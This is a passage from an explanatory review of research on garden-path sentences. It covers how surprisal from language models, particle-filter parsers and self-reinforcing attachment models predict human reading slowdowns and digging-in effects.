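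Zhou and colleagues tried a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the next word's probability. Their parser assigns probabilities to possible trees for the whole sentence while the upcoming words are hidden, as they are by dashes in self-paced reading. The predicted difficulty is how much these probabilities change when the next word appears. Even if a parser gives "remained" too much probability under the wrong reading, the word can still cause a large shift in probability from one tree to another.

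This measure ranked the three ambiguities in the same order as people did, with MV/RR hardest and NP/S easiest. Neither ordinary surprisal nor the category-based surprisal of Arehalli and colleagues did so. The measure still underpredicted the slowdowns, even when the researchers used the garden-path sentences themselves to estimate how much a change slows reading. Word probabilities that are too high are therefore unlikely to be the only problem. The measure was also no better than category-based surprisal at predicting which sentences of the same type were harder.

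The fit improved when Zhou and colleagues used versions of the measure that emphasise changes among the most probable trees. They suggest that people may keep only the likely trees, as a limited parallel parser does. They also suggest that a large change in belief may take disproportionately more time than a small one. This could explain large slowdowns without a separate repair stage, but it wouldn't alone explain why some readers go back and reread a sentence that others read straight through.

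### A proposal with two stages

Timkey and colleagues think limited parallel parsing could still explain part of the difficulty. In their proposal, readers first try to fit each word into one of a few parses. If none of them works, a separate repair process begins. A complete model would need three things:

- the cost of reading a word that fits one of the parses
- a signal that none of them fits
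- the cost of the repair

Surprisal from an RNNG with a narrow beam could supply the first. They suggest using a sudden rise in surprisal for the second, perhaps relative to the word's overall rarity, so that a rare but grammatical word doesn't trigger a repair. They don't offer a way to calculate the third, which would have to account for most of the missing milliseconds.

The signal may be hard to get from these models as well. The experiment mainly found that "remained" isn't improbable enough even when every parse is wrong, so its surprisal may not stand out clearly from that of an unusual word in an ordinary sentence. In the eye-tracking study by Timkey, Huang and colleagues, disambiguating words led to much more rereading time than filler words with similar surprisal, so readers seem to respond to something that surprisal doesn't measure. The surprisal values came from ordinary language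 models. Timkey and colleagues suggest that an RNNG with a narrow beam might better predict when readers look back, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Other human-like limits

The experiment is part of a wider effort to give language models human limitations. Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that large models have become worse at predicting how people read because they predict text too well. One reason is what they memorize in training. A model trained on text about Elvis Presley's birthplace gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't expect that word. An English-speaking child encounters at most about 100 million words by age 12, compared with 15 trillion in the training text of Meta's Llama 3.

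The other reason is that models remember the current text exactly, even thousands of words later, while people forget. Oh and Linzen suggested that this memory might also let models consider several structures at once, which could explain why garden paths give them so little trouble. Linzen then tested this idea with Timkey and Dillon. Their BabyLM models combined two of the proposed limits by learning from roughly as many words as a child encounters and keeping few parses, but they still predicted slowdowns that were much too small.

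Oh and Linzen propose further changes, such as making earlier phrases harder to retrieve or returning to recurrent networks, which must compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary. They also want new experiments that measure what readers remember from earlier in a text, so that researchers can base the limits on human data.

The evidence on memory limits is mixed. Oh and Linzen cite several studies in which models that favoured recent words predicted reading times better. But Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, found that a fading memory helped transformers learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times. Researchers may sometimes be able to limit a model's use of context without retraining it, by taking predictions from its earlier layers. According to *Large Language Models Are Human-Like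 Internally* (2025), these predictions depend less on context than the model's final output does, which may be why they can fit human reading better. Later layers seem to suit data from the Maze task, which makes readers use more of the context, so the right limit may depend on the reading task.

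## Lengthening the ambiguous stretch to test for growing commitment

A parser that keeps only a few parses has more chances to lose the correct one when the disambiguating word comes late. In "As the author wrote the book grew", the noun phrase "the book" looks like the object of "wrote" until the next word. In "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon grew", it goes on looking like the object for two more words. If the garden-path effect is larger in the longer sentence, psycholinguists call the increase a digging-in effect:

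digging-in effect = garden-path effect with a long ambiguous stretch − garden-path effect with a short one

The control sentences need the same extra words, because longer sentences are harder to read anyway. "Grew" is further from its subject in the longer sentence, which could slow readers down even without any ambiguity.

Theories of parsing differ most clearly when the extra words fit both parses equally well.

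| How the parser works | What the extra words do | Garden-path effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every parse | Leave the weights as they were | Stays the same |
| Keeps one parse | Nothing, since there is no second parse to lose | Stays the same, unless a repair takes longer when the mistake is further back |
| Keeps a few parses, chosen partly by chance | Give the correct parse more chances to disappear | Grows |
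| Strengthens whichever parse is ahead | Give the wrong parse time to grow stronger | Grows |

A fully parallel parser can still predict digging-in if the extra words are more probable under the wrong parse than under the correct one. If they are twice as probable and the correct parse started with little weight, its weight falls by about half, and the garden-path effect grows by about one bit.

### An attachment that strengthens itself

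Early evidence for digging-in came from asking people whether sentences were grammatical. Fernanda Ferreira and John Henderson reported in 1991 that people accepted "After the Martians invaded the town was evacuated" 69% of the time, but only 18% when "that the city bordered" followed "the town". In "After the Martians invaded the town the people were evacuated", where "the town" is the object of "invaded", the same extra words lowered acceptance only from 82% to 64%. Reading times were less consistent. In a 1993 eye-tracking study, the same researchers found that people spent longer on the disambiguating word after a short ambiguous stretch than after a long one.

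Tabor and Hutchins (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Sentence Processing*, used 36 sets of sentences like the one about Babylon. In the controls, "wrote" had its own object, as in "As the author wrote the essay the book describing Babylon grew". When 20 students judged the sentences, the extra words reduced acceptance more for garden paths than for controls. Another 48 students read the sentences one word at a time, and the extra words slowed them at "grew" more in garden paths than in controls. These students answered 83% of questions correctly after the long garden paths, compared with 88% or 89% after the other three versions.

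The reading-time result is fragile. The short garden-path sentences caused no reliable slowdown, and the digging-in effect was only just significant across sentences (p = 0.04). It was not significant across sentences in any of four checks that excluded doubtful items or trials with wrong answers. "Grew" was also always the last word, a position Tabor and Hutchins chose to concentrate the slowdown on one word. But a reviewer pointed out that readers may do other things at the end of a sentence, such as going over what they have just read.

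Their explanation is a computer model called SOPARSE, in which every possible attachment between two words has a strength between 0 and 1. The model updates the strengths in repeated cycles:

new strength = old strength + rate × success × old strength × (1 − old strength)

"Success" is positive when an attachment is ahead of its competitors and negative when it is behind. An attachment's strength grows in proportion to its current value, so the leader pulls further ahead. The last factor keeps the strength below 1.

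Suppose that rate × success is 0.5 while "the book" looks like an object and −0.5 once "grew" competes for it. If the wrong attachment starts at 0.5, it reaches 0.63 after one cycle and 0.91 after four. Pushing it back below 0.5 then takes two cycles from 0.63 and six from 0.91. Extra words can therefore strengthen the wrong attachment just by taking up time, even if they give no evidence about the structure.

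Karl Bailey and Fernanda Ferreira tested whether time alone is enough to strengthen commitment to a parse by inserting "uh uh" into spoken sentences. People accepted "Sandra bumped into the busboy and the waiter told her to be careful" 78% of the time when the hesitation came after "waiter", and 93% when it came before. Noises such as a barking dog had a similar effect. But listeners may have taken the hesitation, or even the gap left by the noise, as a sign that a new clause was starting.

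If SOPARSE is right, a correct parse should also become harder to dislodge with time. Paape and Vasishth's *Local coherence and preemptive digging-in effects in German* tested this with sentences about generals who defended besieged cities. In German, the words for "one of the generals besieged cities" can appear in a row in these sentences and look like a clause, although the sentence's grammar rules out that parse. Soon after this sequence, the 40 readers were slower if the real clause had only just begun than if it already contained several phrases. This fits the prediction, but the effect appeared at only one word (p = 0.03), and later in the sentence people read the versions with the misleading sequence faster than those without it.

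### Keeping a random sample of parses

Digging-in can also arise in a parser whose parses never grow stronger. Levy, Reali and Griffiths (2008), in *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing with particle filters*, adapted a statistical method for tracking something uncertain with a limited number of guesses. Each guess is called a particle. Here it is a parse of the words so far, and several particles can have the same parse. At each word, the parser goes through four steps:

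1. Extend each particle's parse up to the next word, choosing at random according to the probabilities of the grammar.
2. Weight each particle by the probability its parse gave to the word that came.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one at random, favouring those with more weight. The same particle can come up more than once.
4. Give all the new particles equal weight and move on.

The average weight in step 2 estimates the word's probability, and so gives its surprisal.

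Parses disappear in step 3, called resampling. If the correct parse has a weight of 0.05 and the parser draws 20 particles, one of them has that parse on average, but the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A lost parse can't come back, because each draw only copies what is already there. The chance of having lost the correct parse therefore grows with every extra word.

With 20 particles, the parser had a viable parse of "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen" in 83% of runs, but it could fit "tripped" as the next word in only 17%. Levy and colleagues then ran it on sentences such as "Tom heard the gossip about the neighbors wasn't true" (NP/S) and one that begins "While the man hunted the deer that was brown and graceful ran" (NP/Z). It failed at the disambiguating verb more often than it did in shorter versions that left out "about the neighbors" and "that was brown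 and graceful". Adding particles reduced failures, but the parser still failed more often on the longer sentences.

They compared these predictions with the judgments of 32 people, who rated the difficulty of 40 such sentences from 0 to 10. For NP/S, the extra words raised the difficulty of ambiguous sentences more than that of the controls, as the model predicted. For NP/Z, this interaction was significant across participants (p = 0.04) but not across sentences (p = 0.2).

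People gave these ratings after reading the whole sentence, so the ratings can't show when the difficulty arose. Levy and colleagues also acknowledge that objects tend to be longer than subjects in English. A long noun phrase is therefore weak evidence for the object parse, so even a parser that kept every parse might find the longer garden paths somewhat harder. They argue that some of the reported effects are too strong for such a weak cue to explain, and that losing particles would magnify the cue's effect.

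### Why sampling makes a word more surprising on average

The 2008 model measured difficulty by how often the parser failed completely. Maina-Kilaas and Levy proved that a longer ambiguous stretch should also slow down readers whose parser doesn't fail, because surprisal is a logarithm.

In the earlier example with two parses, the disambiguating word has a probability of 0.5 under the right parse and 0.004 under the wrong one. If half of readers have only the right parse and half have only the wrong one, the word's average probability is 0.252, which corresponds to a surprisal of 2 bits. But the surprisal is 1 bit for the first group and 8 bits for the second. The average surprisal is therefore 4.5 bits, because low probabilities raise the average far more than high ones lower it.

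The same thing happens whenever the parser draws new particles. If P(old) is the word's probability under the current particles and P(new) its probability after the draw, then

average of −log₂ P(new) ≥ −log₂ (average of P(new)) = −log₂ P(old)

The inequality is Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function, such as −log. The equality holds because the draw is fair, so each parse keeps its share on average. Resampling therefore doesn't change the word's average probability, but it raises the word's average surprisal unless all the particles have the same parse or their parses give the word the same probability.

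Garden-path effects grow because the increase is larger for some words than for others. Maina-Kilaas and Levy give this approximation, where *N* is the number of particles:

increase per draw ≈ 1/(2*N*) × average of (spread ÷ mean)²

The mean and the spread (the standard deviation) describe the word's probability across the current parses. The result is in natural-log units, and multiplying by 1.44 converts it to bits. In the example, the spread is 0.198 in both contexts. The mean is 0.103 in the ambiguous context, where the wrong parse has a weight of 0.8, and 0.401 in the control, where it has a weight of 0.2. The squared ratio of spread to mean is therefore 3.7 in the ambiguous context and 0.24 in the control, so surprisal initially rises about 15 times as fast in the ambiguous context. Because the formula divides by *N*, the increase shrinks towards zero as the parser keeps more particles.

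With three particles, the averages are easy to work out exactly.

| Particles with the right parse | Surprisal | Chance in the ambiguous context | Chance in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 bits | 51.2% | 0.8% |
| One | 2.6 bits | 38.4% | 9.6% |
| Two | 1.6 bits | 9.6% | 38.4% |
| Three | 1.0 bit | 0.8% | 51.2% |

The average surprisal is 5.2 bits in the ambiguous context and 1.4 bits in the control, so the garden-path effect is 3.8 bits. This effect lies between the earlier values of 2.0 bits for a reader who keeps both parses and 4.2 bits for one who keeps a single parse picked at random.

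If one more word arrives that fits both parses equally well, the parser resamples its three particles and the effect rises to 4.1 bits. With further resampling the effect levels off at 4.2 bits, because by then all three particles almost always have the same parse. For a parser that had only one parse from the start, the effect is 4.2 bits however long the ambiguous stretch is. Digging-in of this kind therefore requires a parser that keeps more than one parse but not very many.

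The total increase, from keeping every parse to having only one, also has an exact formula:

total increase = Σ before(T) × log₂(before(T) ÷ after(T))

T is a parse of the words so far, and "before" and "after" are its weights before and after the disambiguating word. Levy's account of surprisal uses the same divergence with the two distributions swapped. The version here comes to 3.3 bits in the ambiguous context and 1.1 bits in the control.

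How quickly the parser loses all but one parse depends on the number of particles. Maina-Kilaas and Levy estimate the time with a formula from population genetics, where variants of a gene disappear by chance in the same way. With the weights in the example, the average is about one word per particle. A parser with 25 particles therefore takes about 25 words, so the garden-path effect grows by only about 0.1 bits per word.

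The proofs assume that the extra words carry no information about the structure. Real words nearly always carry some, so the prediction is that a longer stretch adds more difficulty than it would for a fully parallel parser reading the same words.

The wrong parse must also give the disambiguating word a nonzero probability. If the wrong parse in the example gave it 0 instead of 0.004, surprisal would be infinite whenever all three particles had that parse, which happens 51% of the time in the ambiguous context, so the average would be infinite too. A theory with a strict grammar needs a separate account of what readers do when no parse fits. The 2008 model, for example, counted failures instead of using surprisal.

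Maina-Kilaas and Levy suggest that the enlarged effects could help explain why language models underpredict human slowdowns. Timkey and colleagues expect particle filters to fall short for the same reason that their beam search does.

### The opposite pattern in language models

Futrell and colleagues adapted Tabor and Hutchins's sentences for the four networks described earlier. They moved the extra words instead of adding them, so that "As" and "grew" were always equally far apart:

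- Short stretch: As the author studying Babylon in ancient times wrote the book grew
- Long stretch: As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew

None of the networks showed digging-in. The garden-path effect was reliably smaller with the long stretch in the Wikipedia LSTM and the small LSTM, and length made no reliable difference in the large LSTM or the recurrent neural network grammar.

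Futrell and colleagues interpret the smaller effects as forgetting. They suggest that over a long stretch, the network gradually loses the information that "the book" is probably the object of "wrote". This is plausible for an LSTM, which keeps a running summary of the text, but less so for transformers, which can still use every earlier word. Maina-Kilaas and Levy found the same pattern in 16 transformers with up to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. On the sentences from their self-paced reading experiment, the longer stretch reduced the garden-path effect by about 0.9 bits. They say it is unclear why this happens.

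The garden-path effect can shrink even if the correct parse gains no weight. Suppose the correct parse has a weight of 1/16 throughout, and the wrong parse always gives "grew" a probability of 1/16,384. If "grew" has a probability of 1/16 under the correct parse, the effect is 4.0 bits. If the extra words make other continuations more likely, so that this probability falls to 1/256, the effect is only 3.7 bits. It shrinks because the wrong parse now contributes a larger share of the total probability of "grew".

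The results are evidence against a gradual loss of the correct parse in these models, since that loss should have increased the garden-path effect as the ambiguous stretch got longer. They are weaker evidence that the models keep several parses, because a model that had only the object parse from the beginning would have no correct parse to lose and wouldn't show digging-in either. Running the two-control test at both lengths could separate these cases.

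### Testing readers before the end of the sentence

In the same paper, Maina-Kilaas and Levy report two experiments on people that used NP/Z sentences such as "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy for hiring changed". The short versions left out "for hiring". In some sentences "changed" was the last word, as in Tabor and Hutchins's experiments. In others, more words followed, such as "for a second time".

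The analysis included 167 readers in the Maze task and 225 in self-paced reading. Both groups showed a clear garden-path effect but no reliable digging-in. For each position of the disambiguating word, the table gives the change in the garden-path effect from the short to the long stretch, which is four times the coefficient in the paper's statistical model. The last column gives the prediction from the 16 language models' surprisal.

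| Task | Position of the disambiguating word | Change in people | Probability that the change has this sign | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Before the end | −73 ms | 76% | −19 ms |
| Maze | Last word | +375 ms | 97.4% | −16 ms |
| Self-paced reading | Before the end | −35 ms | 83% | −0.2 ms |
| Self-paced reading | Last word | +79 ms | 93% | −0.1 ms |

Maina-Kilaas and Levy required a probability above 97.5% to count a change as significant, and none of the human results reached it. The large increase in the Maze task fell 0.1 percentage points short, but only 8 of the task's 30 sentences ended with the disambiguating word. In self-paced reading, where every sentence appeared in both forms, the evidence that position matters was also just short, at 96.6%.

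Positive trends appeared only at the end of the sentence, where surprisal predicts reading times poorly even without an ambiguity. In self-paced reading, people took 232 milliseconds longer than predicted on the last word of the unambiguous sentences, compared with 17 milliseconds when the same word came earlier. Readers may do more end-of-sentence processing after a long garden path. That would also fit the earlier findings, since people judge grammaticality or rate difficulty only after they finish reading.

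Another comparison takes into account the information in the extra words. If readers lose parses that a language model keeps, the model should underpredict their reading times by more after a long stretch than after a short one. When the disambiguating word came before the end, surprisal underpredicted reading times in the Maze task by 522 milliseconds with the short stretch and 513 with the long one. In self-paced reading, the gaps were 63 and 59 milliseconds. The extra words didn't widen the gap in either task.

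### What the results mean for limited parallelism

How much these experiments rule out depends on how long a reader takes to recover from losing the correct parse. With three particles, one extra word raises the chance that none of them has the correct parse from 51% to 63%. If every loss leads to a 500-millisecond repair, as in the earlier invented example, the average slowdown should grow by about 60 milliseconds. The experiments show no such growth before the end of the sentence, but their estimates are too uncertain to exclude it.

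If surprisal alone slows readers, the predicted effect is far smaller. In the same example, one extra word adds 0.3 bits, or about 0.6 milliseconds at GPT-2's rate of roughly 2 milliseconds per bit in self-paced reading. An experiment of this size couldn't detect that difference. A particle filter that adds no separate time for repair could therefore be correct even though nobody sees its digging-in effect in reading times.

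Maina-Kilaas and Levy argue that if digging-in doesn't occur in real time, readers can't be resampling regularly and would have to hold on to improbable parses for longer than seems efficient. Levy and colleagues had already described a parser that could do this. It keeps a limited number of parses and resamples them only when their weights have become very uneven, so it would lose none during an uninformative stretch.

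The two papers differ on parsers that drop parses by rank instead of by chance. Maina-Kilaas and Levy expect beam search to produce at least as much digging-in as a particle filter. Levy and colleagues thought that Jurafsky's parser, which uses a relative cut-off, couldn't explain digging-in. Levy and colleagues seem right about words that carry no information, because such words don't change the ratio between two parses' probabilities, so a parse that survives the cut-off once will keep surviving it.

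A parser that keeps a fixed number of parses could still lose the correct one if the extra words are themselves ambiguous. "Describing Babylon" can describe the book or what the author was doing, so variants of the wrong parse could displace the correct one. But the recurrent neural network grammar in Futrell and colleagues' study kept only 10 parses and showed no reliable digging-in.

The case against self-reinforcing attachments is somewhat stronger, because SOPARSE predicts that the disambiguating word itself will take longer to read, wherever it comes in the sentence. But it is still unclear from the human data whether a longer ambiguous stretch makes garden paths slightly harder, slightly easier or neither. The self-paced reading analysis also left out trials with wrong answers to the comprehension question. If readers who lose the correct parse often fail to recover it, excluding those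 trials may have removed some of the strongest cases of digging-in, although accuracy didn't differ reliably between conditions.

Maina-Kilaas and Levy add that NP/Z sentences may be so difficult that they disrupt the process that produces digging-in. NP/S sentences are easier, and the 2008 ratings showed digging-in more clearly for them than for NP/Z sentences. Reading times for NP/S sentences that continue past the disambiguating word would therefore be a better test.
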